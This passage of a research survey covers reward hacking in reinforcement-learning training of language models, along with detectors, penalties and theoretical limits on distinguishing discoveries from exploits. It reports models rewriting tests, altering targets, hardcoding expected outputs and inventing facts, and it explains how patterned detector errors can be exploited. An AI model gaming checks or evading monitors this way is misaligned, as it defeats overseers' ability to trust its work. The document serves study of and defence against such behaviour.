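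Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that it confirmed:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people did this and got the same result.
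3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. The community put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Each item blocks a different way for a worthless result to pass. The first guards against a badly specified goal, the third against a proof of something else, and the fourth against a bug in one checker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in his check were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Comparing the files, like timing a program on a separate machine, rules out changes to the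 tools that judge the result.

None of these checks depends on how much the proof resembles earlier mathematics. People only had to judge whether a short statement meant what it should, and programs could check the rest. This lets a system search freely, but only when people can write down the goal exactly.

### Penalties on tampering

Most checks are easier to game than Lean. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies a check that the model can change. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns one file with the problem and its solution, and another with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the solution solves the original problem. The model can therefore cheat by rewriting either the test or the problem.

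When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on the proxy reward, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the task. The researchers then added a common preliminary step, training the models on 15,599 examples written by a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these examples contained cheating, but the usual filter kept them because they passed the test. After this step, several more models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5-7B, which cheated in 96% of cases in the final evaluation.

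Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on this model. The first was to forbid tampering in the prompt. The second was to penalize it, so that a cheating answer earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1. The third was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it can use the loophole and removes this instruction afterward. The hope is that the model will connect cheating with the instruction and stop when the instruction is gone. The fourth was to remove the cheating examples before the preliminary training.

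| Remedy | Exploit rate | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | collapsed |
| Mild prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | settled near 40% |
| Strict prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | below 20% | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty on tampering | below 20% | recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the cheating examples | near 0% | about 78% |

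The results for prompting show why the two columns belong together. A model that solves nothing and never cheats has a perfect exploit rate.

Removing the examples worked best, but it addresses only cheating that a model learns from examples, and two of the eight models had learned to cheat without any. The penalty can help in those cases too. Developers don't need to know the right answer to apply it, because in this task a program can detect cheating by comparing the returned files with the originals. An honest solution doesn't incur the penalty, however unusual it is.

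Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned 0. Cheating therefore still earned more on problems that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't solve, and the penalty probably worked because the model could solve many problems without cheating.

The penalty also reduced a kind of cheating it did not target. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, models trained on the number game cheated by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs. Before this training, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed those tests did this. The rate was 38% after training without a penalty and 15% after training with the largest penalty. On a harder set of problems, the largest penalty lowered the rate from 14% to 3%. The penalty may have taught the model something general about cheating, or it may only have kept training from rewarding the habit.

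### How accurate a detector has to be

Detecting an exploit is usually harder than comparing two files. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalizing detected exploits with inoculation prompting in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on a coding task and a medical conversation task. Its best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in reward hacking. It also reports that imperfect detectors caused problems and that results varied widely between runs.

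Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less favorable results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using the same model and ten training runs per setting. In their coding task, a program can replace the function that is supposed to test it. Without a detector, every run on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. They then penalized answers flagged by one of two detectors: a large language model acting as a judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model solved about as many problems as before training.

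Simulated detectors that made random errors did at least as well, even when they were right only 70% of the time. A real detector's errors follow a pattern, which a model can learn to exploit during training. Wong and colleagues found that, as a result, a detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work.

If a detector's errors are random, it is also possible to calculate how accurate it must be for honest attempts to earn more than exploits. In the coding task, a program earns 0.5 for running and 3 more for passing the tests, and loses 3 if it is flagged. If the detector is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages more, about 1.25 after false alarms.

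More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability *s*, honesty pays better when

detector accuracy > 1 − *s*/2.

The detector must be right at least 82.5% of the time when *s* is 35%, and at least 99.5% of the time when *s* is 1%. A penalty of this size is thus least effective on the hardest problems, where a discovery would be worth the most. Another result from Wong and colleagues is consistent with this. When they chose easier problems, which raised the model's success rate before training from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

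A larger penalty would lower the accuracy required, but it would also punish honest work more severely when the detector is wrong and give the model more to gain from fooling the detector. Wong and colleagues tried doubling the penalty and making it proportional to the detector's suspicion score. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

They used these lessons to improve the detectors for two other tasks. In one, the model gives medical advice and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, it writes short biographies, and the reward puts so much weight on detail that the model learns to invent facts. The researchers made both detectors more sensitive, added easier problems, and used a stronger judge. With the probe, they also removed flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. The table compares the results with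 those from training without a detector.

| Task and detector | Change in exploit rate | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | −22.4 points | 1.2 points lower |
| Medical advice, judge | −23.2 points | unchanged |
| Biographies, probe | −9 points | 11% of claims supported, no change |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 points | 32% of claims supported, up from 11% |

In the medical task, both detectors reduced the exploit rate to the level of training without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The biography task was harder. With the judge, the reference text supported 32% of the model's factual claims, compared with 23% before training and 49% after training on a better-balanced reward. The judge stopped the exploit but kept only about a third of the possible gain in accuracy. Fixing the reward worked better here, and Wong and colleagues also say that monitoring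 is no substitute for careful design of the training task. They conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance.

### Constraining how a model reads the task

Another approach penalizes changes in how a model reads its task, while leaving its answers free. A language model predicts the next token all the way through the prompt, before it begins to answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses these predictions in a method called prompt KL regularization. At each token of the prompt, the method measures the KL divergence between the predictions of the model in training and those of the reference model. Training then maximizes

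average proxy reward − β × (KL divergence on the prompt).

The penalty in prompt KL regularization does not depend on the answer. In the program-speeding example, the ordinary KL penalty is 9.21 nats for a policy that always gives the new algorithm. With prompt KL regularization, the penalty for the same policy can be zero, provided that the model still makes the same predictions about the prompt.

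In three tasks of different sizes, models trained this way exploited the reward less than 3% of the time, while ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%. Their true accuracy was at least as good as with ordinary training. The developers didn't have to change the reward or describe the exploits.

The formula alone can't explain this success. A model could in principle process the prompt as before and then always tamper with the timer, and this would also incur no penalty. The method must therefore depend on how neural networks learn. The same parameters process the prompt and produce the answer, so learning to exploit a reward may usually change how the model represents the task. For example, the model might come to represent a request to make a program faster as a request for a low timer reading.

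Two further experiments in the paper support this explanation. Adjusting a model's internal activity while it processed the prompt combined low exploit rates with high accuracy better than adjusting it during the answer. Transplanting the activity produced by the prompt from one model to another could transfer or reduce reward hacking.

This is good evidence that a penalty can prevent exploits while leaving a model much freer than an ordinary KL penalty does. It is still unclear whether it also leaves room for discoveries. A mathematician may solve a problem by recognizing it as a problem in another field, and a model that learned to do this would probably read the prompt differently too. High average accuracy doesn't show whether the penalty allows such solutions.

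Related methods also work on a model's internal activity. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, identify directions in that activity associated with reward hacking and adjust the model along them. This greatly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of capability, and directions found in coding tasks also worked in other areas. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, instead give less weight in training to attempts that an internal measure marks as shortcuts. Both models they studied failed in their first attempts to rewrite the test, because the rewritten tests contained cases that the models' own programs couldn't pass. Developers who look for failed attempts may therefore get a warning before cheating starts to earn reward.

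### Exploits of a new kind

A penalty on exploits works only if someone or something identifies them, and a detector can easily be too narrow. In the number game, the two models that cheated most clearly used different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, left the test alone and changed the target number. A detector that checked only the test file would have caught nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's exploits but none of Qwen2.5-3B's.

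Wong and colleagues found a similar gap with learned detectors. For the coding task, they trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs, which required letting the model cheat first. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, none ended in reward hacking. For the biographies, they used a probe trained on a general collection of invented facts. It caught 68% of exploits in the data used to set it up, but only about 30% of those that appeared as reward hacking took hold.

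Developers can find the new exploits and train again, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, but the next round of training favors behavior that exploits any remaining errors in the reward. If a single exploit could cause a catastrophe, such repairs come too late, and the case for general caution is much stronger.

### Work without a sound checker

Most open-ended work, such as giving advice or writing a report, has no equivalent of Lean. Developers often use a language model as the judge, and then the argument for dropping the KL penalty no longer applies. But keeping the penalty may not help much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of a judge that doesn't reason before it decides, both without a KL penalty and with four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking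 in every case.

A common way to make such judgments more reliable is to compare each answer with one known to be good, but this can bring back the penalty on unfamiliar behavior. In the medical task of Wong and colleagues, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with a physician's earlier reply, so a better diagnosis than the physician's would count as wrong. In the biography task, a language model checks each claim against the beginning of a Wikipedia article and rejects any the text doesn't support, including true facts the text leaves out.

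The problem is smaller in mathematics, because a correct method, however unusual, still reaches the same number. It disappears in Lean, which can check a proof without comparing it to an earlier one. So how much freedom a repaired reward gives a system depends on whether the check tests the work itself or its agreement with existing work.

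## Can the two be told apart without new evidence?

Without a check like Lean's, designers have only the proxy reward and a record of what the reference policy does. In the worst case, that is not enough to tell a discovery from an exploit. Any method that does better must rely on another assumption about the reward, the data or the judge.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the designers of the program-speeding system can't understand the code of the two novel answers, so they call them A and B. In one world, A is the new algorithm, with a true reward of 1, and B is the exploit, with a true reward of −1. In the other, the true rewards are swapped. Both answers have a reference probability of 0.0001 and a proxy reward of 1 in either world.

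A method that uses only these numbers must behave the same way in both worlds. Suppose it gives A with probability *a*, B with probability *b*, and the routine answer the rest of the time. Its average true reward in the first world is

0.5(1 − *a* − *b*) + *a* − *b*.

In the second world, *a* and *b* are swapped. The average reward over the two worlds is 0.5(1 − *a* − *b*), which is at most 0.5, while someone who knew the true rewards could earn 1 in either world. Every method therefore falls at least 0.5 short of 1 in at least one world. Always giving the routine answer falls exactly 0.5 short in both, so no method has a better worst case.

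An honest check of A or B would settle the question, but typical samples rarely contain either. A longer record of proxy rewards only adds more 1s for both.

More feedback doesn't help either if it never reflects the difference. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows this for an agent that learns from comparisons and has two options. If the feedback were accurate, one option would beat a fixed reference attempt slightly more than half the time, and the other exactly half the time. Instead, the feedback is a fair coin toss for both. Averaged over the two possible cases, in which one or the other option is better, any method picks the worse option half the time. If the better option's advantage is 10 percentage points, the agent makes 500 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds, for a total loss of 50.

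### A limit on every method

Huang and colleagues prove a more general limit for methods that choose among a reference policy's answers using their probabilities and proxy rewards. They compare the method with another policy π\*, and measure how poorly the reference policy covers π\* by

*C* = Σ π\*(*y*)²/π_ref(*y*).

As before, ε² is the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy. For any method, and any *C* from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case with coverage no worse than *C* in which the method's average true reward falls short of that of π\* by at least

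¼√(*C*ε²).

This applies to the example if we add 1 to every reward, so that rewards run from 0 to 2. The routine answer is then worth 1.5 and the new algorithm 2. The shift leaves ε² at 0.0004, and *C* is 10,000 for a policy that always gives the new algorithm. The bound is ¼ × √4 = 0.5, which equals the new algorithm's advantage over the routine answer. A method with no further information therefore can't guarantee a smaller loss than always giving the routine answer would.

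In the proof, Huang and colleagues set the proxy to zero for every answer and choose the true reward after seeing what the method does. If the method keeps to the reference policy, they can make A worth about 2, which the method almost always misses. If it always gives A, they can make A worth about −2. In both cases the proxy is wrong by about 2 on one answer in 10,000 and almost exactly right on the rest, so ε² is still 0.0004.

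The bound doesn't show that such cases are common, and it assumes nothing about how rewards generalize from one answer to another. The proof lets the true reward take any value, so the match with the example is only an illustration. The two-worlds argument, however, reaches 0.5 without leaving the original range. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a proxy's accuracy, so their bounds may be conservative.

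A similarly general theorem by Skalse and others, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), describes when a proxy reward is unhackable. A proxy is unhackable if no policy change that raises the average proxy reward lowers the average true reward. If training can vary the policy freely, even within a small range, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. If training chooses from a finite list of policies, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful changes that exist when a proxy is hackable.

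### How rewards generalize

In practice, rewards are not arbitrary. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar point about datasets. According to a well-known result, no learning method does well on every problem. One version of that result treats all possible datasets as equally likely, but almost all of those are noise that no short program could reproduce, whereas real datasets compress very well. The paper finds that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns, and that networks designed for images keep this bias on tabular data unrelated to images.

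A preference for simple rules might make the swapped world unlikely, but it can still favor the exploit. A rule that rewards working programs is simpler than one with an exception for a particular algorithm. A rule that rewards any low timer reading is simpler still, and it fits all the ordinary answers while giving the exploit a 1.

The designers could also assume smoothness, which means that similar answers have similar true rewards. Suppose the true reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between answers. If the new algorithm is 0.3 units from a well-tested method worth 0.9, its true reward is at least 0.6. The designers can then prefer the new algorithm to the routine answer without having tried it.

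But the exploit may be the routine program with one extra line. If it is only 0.1 units away from that program, the same assumption would make it worth at least 0.4, when it is really worth −1. The assumption must therefore allow the true reward to change by at least 15 per unit. With that limit, the designers can conclude only that the new algorithm is worth at least −3.6, which is uninformative. Smoothness helps only if the measure of distance puts tampering far from honest work, even when the code is nearly the same.

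The local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume is also a form of smoothness. It has to hold under some way of describing situations, but the agent doesn't need to know which one.

### A good result for the usual reason

Another idea is to ask what caused the high score. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a proposal from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the example of cameras watching a diamond in a vault. Normally they show a diamond because light reflects off the real one. If a robber swaps in a replica or tampers with the cameras, the picture looks the same but has a different cause. ARC wants to explain, in terms of a model's internal workings, why the model predicts a normal picture in trusted cases. Designers could then check whether that explanation also covers a new case.

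In the program-speeding example, a routine improvement and a new algorithm both lower the timer reading by making the program finish its work sooner. The exploit lowers it by interfering with the timer. A check on what caused the lower reading could therefore accept the new algorithm even if nothing like it appears in the data.

A commenter on the proposal objected that a new cancer drug can't work for the normal reason, because there is no earlier cure to compare it with. Paul Christiano (2022), who wrote the proposal, replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but needn't stay healthy for the normal reason. Only the connection between the real result and the measurement has to stay the same. Some discoveries would change that connection, though. For example, if an honest program moves its work to a second processor, a timer on the first may stop early, and the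 check might flag the program along with the exploit.

ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation when it published the proposal. ARC later described a revised plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model and to use that structure to estimate the model's behavior.

An efficient test may also not always be able to distinguish two causes of the same result. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *a*. This gives a quick test for primes, but some rare non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, also pass. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who used this test to search for a prime with another rare property might find a Carmichael number instead.

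Better tests examine the intermediate steps. When *n* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 have squares that leave 1 when divided by *n*. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, which is neither 1 nor 560, yet 67² leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. According to ARC, such tests were unknown until the 1970s. The post's author knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that lack an efficient test to distinguish them, but gave only about a 20% chance that there is a general principle strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient test exists, inspecting the model's internals won't solve the problem either.

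Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried simpler detectors on two language models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned what the models' internal activity looked like on easy questions with names from the first group. The test used hard questions and names that were new to the detectors, so even the correct answers came in unfamiliar situations.

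On average across tasks, the best detector rated a random faulty-rule case as more anomalous than a random normal one 93.6% of the time for Mistral 7B and 79.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would give 50%. When both rules led to the same answer, the figure for Mistral was still 92.6%, so the detector did not depend on the answers differing. However, it had access to unlabeled test cases, and no detector worked on every model and task. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, many were close to guessing. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but are not ready for high stakes. The test comes closer than most to measuring how detectors rate unfamiliar good behavior, although a hard question is much less unusual than a discovery.

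### Observation, proof and understanding

New observations can tell the two worlds apart if they measure the true reward. In the example, trying A once and measuring its true reward is enough. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the related open problem of turning one ambiguous bad action into clear evidence by testing variations of the same situation. For the program, designers could change the input size and see whether the improvement remains.

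AISI also distinguishes errors in human labels from errors a reward model makes when generalizing from those labels. More labels from the same judges can fix generalization errors, but not the judges' blind spots. If the judges are right apart from random noise, learning can be quite fast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for one version of their repair method, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average loss. With the coin-toss feedback described earlier, the average loss never falls.

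A proof needs no new observations, but it adds information that the proxy lacks. For the program, the proof would have to show that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input and takes fewer steps.

An overseer who understands the behavior can also provide the missing information. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Better oversight widens the spotlight, while MONA keeps the agent inside it, which excludes good strategies that nobody understands.

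The table lists what each approach assumes when it accepts the new algorithm and rejects the exploit.

| Approach | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer or KL penalty | The exploit is rarer or scores lower | With equal rarity and scores, the odds don't change |
| Offline pessimism | The data include enough honest rewards for the new algorithm | The rewards come from the faulty timer |
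| Penalty on doubt | The exploit's score is more doubtful | The exploit looks more ordinary |
| Smooth rewards | Tampering is far from honest work | One line of code makes the difference |
| Check on causes | The discovery affects the measurement in the usual way | The discovery changes how the measurement works |
| Mentor or overseer | The judge can see why the new algorithm is good | The exploit is more convincing |
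| Repaired reward | The check tests the work itself | The check still has a gap |

### Deciding when the tie remains

If none of these assumptions holds, the designers still have to choose. With the example's rewards, an unfamiliar high-scoring answer beats the routine one on average only if its chance of being good is above 75%, as the opening section showed. Here the chance is 50%, because the reference policy gives both novel answers equally often, so the designers should keep the routine answer.

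In general, using the unfamiliar answer pays on average when

*p* > loss/(gain + loss),

where the gain is how much better than the routine answer a good one would be, and the loss is how much worse a bad one would be.

| Situation | Gain | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Designers can quickly undo most of the harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| The new algorithm is worth 100 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
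| The exploit is worth −1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000.5 | 99.95% |
| Both extremes | 99.5 | 1,000.5 | 91% |

People who agree about the evidence can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Suppose they all think 90% of such answers are good. A developer who tests programs on spare machines and can restore the old version should use the answers, but the operator of a power grid, where a bad answer could cause a loss of 1,000, should not. Someone guarding against the worst case would refuse them at any probability below 100%.

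People may also disagree about *p*, since a very high score can come from real quality or from a large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the likelier source depends on how common very large errors are. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.99, then on average about 98% of a score's excess over the mean is real, however high the score. If errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common, the paper advises against selecting less than the top 14%, even at the same correlation. Kwa and colleagues note that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for most of it. A huge score may then be almost entirely real or almost entirely error.

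It also matters which answers the errors affect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In that example, the true value falls faster as the score rises when extreme errors are rarer. Designers who have checked only ordinary answers may know little about how large the extreme errors are or where they occur.

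An imperfect detector may be good enough when the stakes are modest. Suppose the system has found one good novel answer and one bad one, and uses whichever looks less anomalous. If the detector ranked them correctly 79.1% of the time, as in the Llama test, the average true reward would be 0.58, slightly better than the routine answer. At 93.6%, as in the Mistral test, it would be 0.87. Neither detector would be nearly accurate enough if an exploit could cause a loss of 1,000.

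A safe and reliable test is worth most when the decision is close. With the original stakes and *p* at 75%, the designers expect 0.5 whether or not they use the unfamiliar answer. If they can test it first and return to the routine answer when it fails, they expect 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The test is therefore worth up to 0.375 to them. At 99%, it would be worth only 0.015.

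## What caution costs in capability

A cautious training method can slow a system's learning, lower the best performance it will ever reach, or leave it with fewer ways to solve a problem. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from language models trained with verifiable rewards, because researchers can add or remove a KL penalty and count the correct answers.

### The ceiling in theory

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the reference policy solves a problem with probability *p*. By the formula for the KL optimum, the best penalized policy solves it with probability

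*p*·exp(1/β) / [1 − *p* + *p*·exp(1/β)].

The table shows this ceiling for three problems of different difficulty.

| β | Reference solves it once in 100 attempts | Once in a million | Once in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In most of the studies below, β is 0.001 or less. An ideal penalty that small would withhold almost nothing, but it would also offer almost no protection, because it would withhold just as little from an exploit that the checker accepts.

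*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This hybrid solved 18.4%, with only about 4% of its tokens coming from the trained model.

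The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of which came from the trained model. If the base model gives each of these a probability of 30%, always using them adds ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, per token and about 300 nats per answer. The reward for a correct answer is 1, while the penalty for 300 nats would be 12 at β = 0.04 and 0.3 at β = 0.001. In theory, 2.3 nats is enough to raise the success rate on a problem from the base model's 10% to 100%, because the policy only has to drop the wrong answers. But a network can't identify the wrong answers in advance, so it has to change how it works through the problem. A limit of 10 nats per answer, like the smaller budget in the experiment with the silent teacher, would allow only about eight of the 250 tokens.

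These figures are rough because training algorithms rescale the rewards, but they suggest that a KL limit strict enough to hinder an exploit could also block an ordinary improvement in mathematics.

Capability is also limited when a model rarely samples a correct answer, and removing the KL penalty doesn't make the first success any more likely. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so if they all fail, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the problems where a model most needs a new idea. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training draws 16 answers at a time, only about one group in 625 contains a success.

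### Speed and collapse

A penalty can also prevent training collapse, a sudden deterioration in the model's outputs or scores. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about rooms shown in videos, such as how far apart two objects are. Training collapsed without a KL penalty but not with a penalty of weight β = 0.0001. Training with the penalty raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 23.3 to 35.4, slightly above GPT-4o's 34.0. Liao and colleagues suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of task.

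The tiny penalty did not prevent reward hacking. The model sometimes earned the reward for correct formatting while leaving out the observations it was supposed to write. When the researchers added a reward for length, some of its responses just repeated the formatting tags.

Larger penalties more clearly reduce capability. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that GRPO with β = 0.04 collapsed later than with a smaller penalty but reached much lower accuracy. *ARMOR* raised β to 1 as a stress test, and training became stable only because the model could hardly explore.

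Some developers have decided that even a small KL penalty reduces capability too much. In his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Nathan Lambert says that when training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version had none. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 don't use one either. According to Lambert, the main danger in long tasks with many tool calls is a mismatch between the policy that generates the samples and the one that learns from them. Developers now handle this by ignoring tokens on which the two differ too much, but the policy can still move away from its starting point over time.

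Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and others, who found that even without the penalty, reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original policy when others would score as well. In their experiments, a larger KL divergence from the original policy also predicted that a model would forget more of its earlier skills. Staying close therefore helps a model keep those skills, a benefit that a test of the new skill alone would miss.

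The best penalty strength may change during training. *EXPO* (2026) argues that the penalty should be weaker when a model fails most of its problems, so that it can try new kinds of reasoning, and stronger when it already succeeds. This seems sensible if the checker is sound, but if the model can exploit the checker, this approach would weaken the penalty on the problems where an exploit has the greatest advantage over honest work.

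### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also keep the penalty and move the reference policy. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA on a very long training run that took about 16,000 GPU hours in total. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason at length, and used about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

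The researchers kept β, the weight on the KL term, at 0.0001. As training went on, the KL term could still come to dominate the objective, and the updates shrank. They therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model and restarted the optimizer, which keeps a running record of past updates. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of programming problems fell sharply. After a reset, the scores improved again.

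By the end of training, accuracy on a single attempt had risen by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 25.1 in science. The score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, though part of this came from the model learning to put answers in the required format. The model often made little progress on harder puzzle categories.

The run shows that training with a small penalty can keep improving a model for a long time. It doesn't show how much the resets contributed, because each reset also restarted the optimizer, and in later stages the researchers added data, penalized responses that didn't end properly, drew more samples per prompt and allowed longer answers.

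In theory, resetting the reference policy between training stages limits how far the policy can move in each stage, but not in total. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy raises a 1-in-a-million answer to 2.2%. If that policy becomes the new reference and training starts again at the same β, the answer rises to 99.8%. Two stages at β = 0.1 have the same result as one stage at β = 0.05. Resets would raise the probability of an exploit in the same way, so designers need to check each new reference for exploits before using it.

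### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

How much capability a penalty can block depends on how much reinforcement learning would discover without it. Researchers usually study this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45% because it solves the first problem much more reliably, but its average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

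Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Almost all the problems a trained model could solve were ones its base could also solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did let a model solve more problems than its base could.

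Members of the NVIDIA team behind *Scaling Up RL* had used a method called ProRL to argue that longer training lets models solve problems they couldn't before. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base solved. Losses also exceeded gains overall for every other model they compared. There were exceptions on individual tasks, including three kinds of puzzle on which the first ProRL version stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts tested.

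In one comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset either by imitating worked solutions or with DAPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the imitation model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model solved 66.9% and the DAPO model solved 55.2%. The base model solved 63.2% with 256 attempts, so DAPO had reduced coverage while imitation had increased it.

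With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and almost always in 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that within 8,192 attempts the base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Some of the base model's lead could come from guessing more widely. Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers in mathematics and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of the problems.

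Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer the strongest reply in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial task whose rules they knew completely, and trained a small model on it from scratch. The model has to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by replacing groups of letters. One rule might let it replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model has to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a".

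Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts. It first became better at single steps, then found combined steps, and later reused them repeatedly.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They had taught the model single steps but no combined ones. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems in the four harder groups in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of each group's 40 problems within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid combined step. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a kind of combined step that the training had never required.

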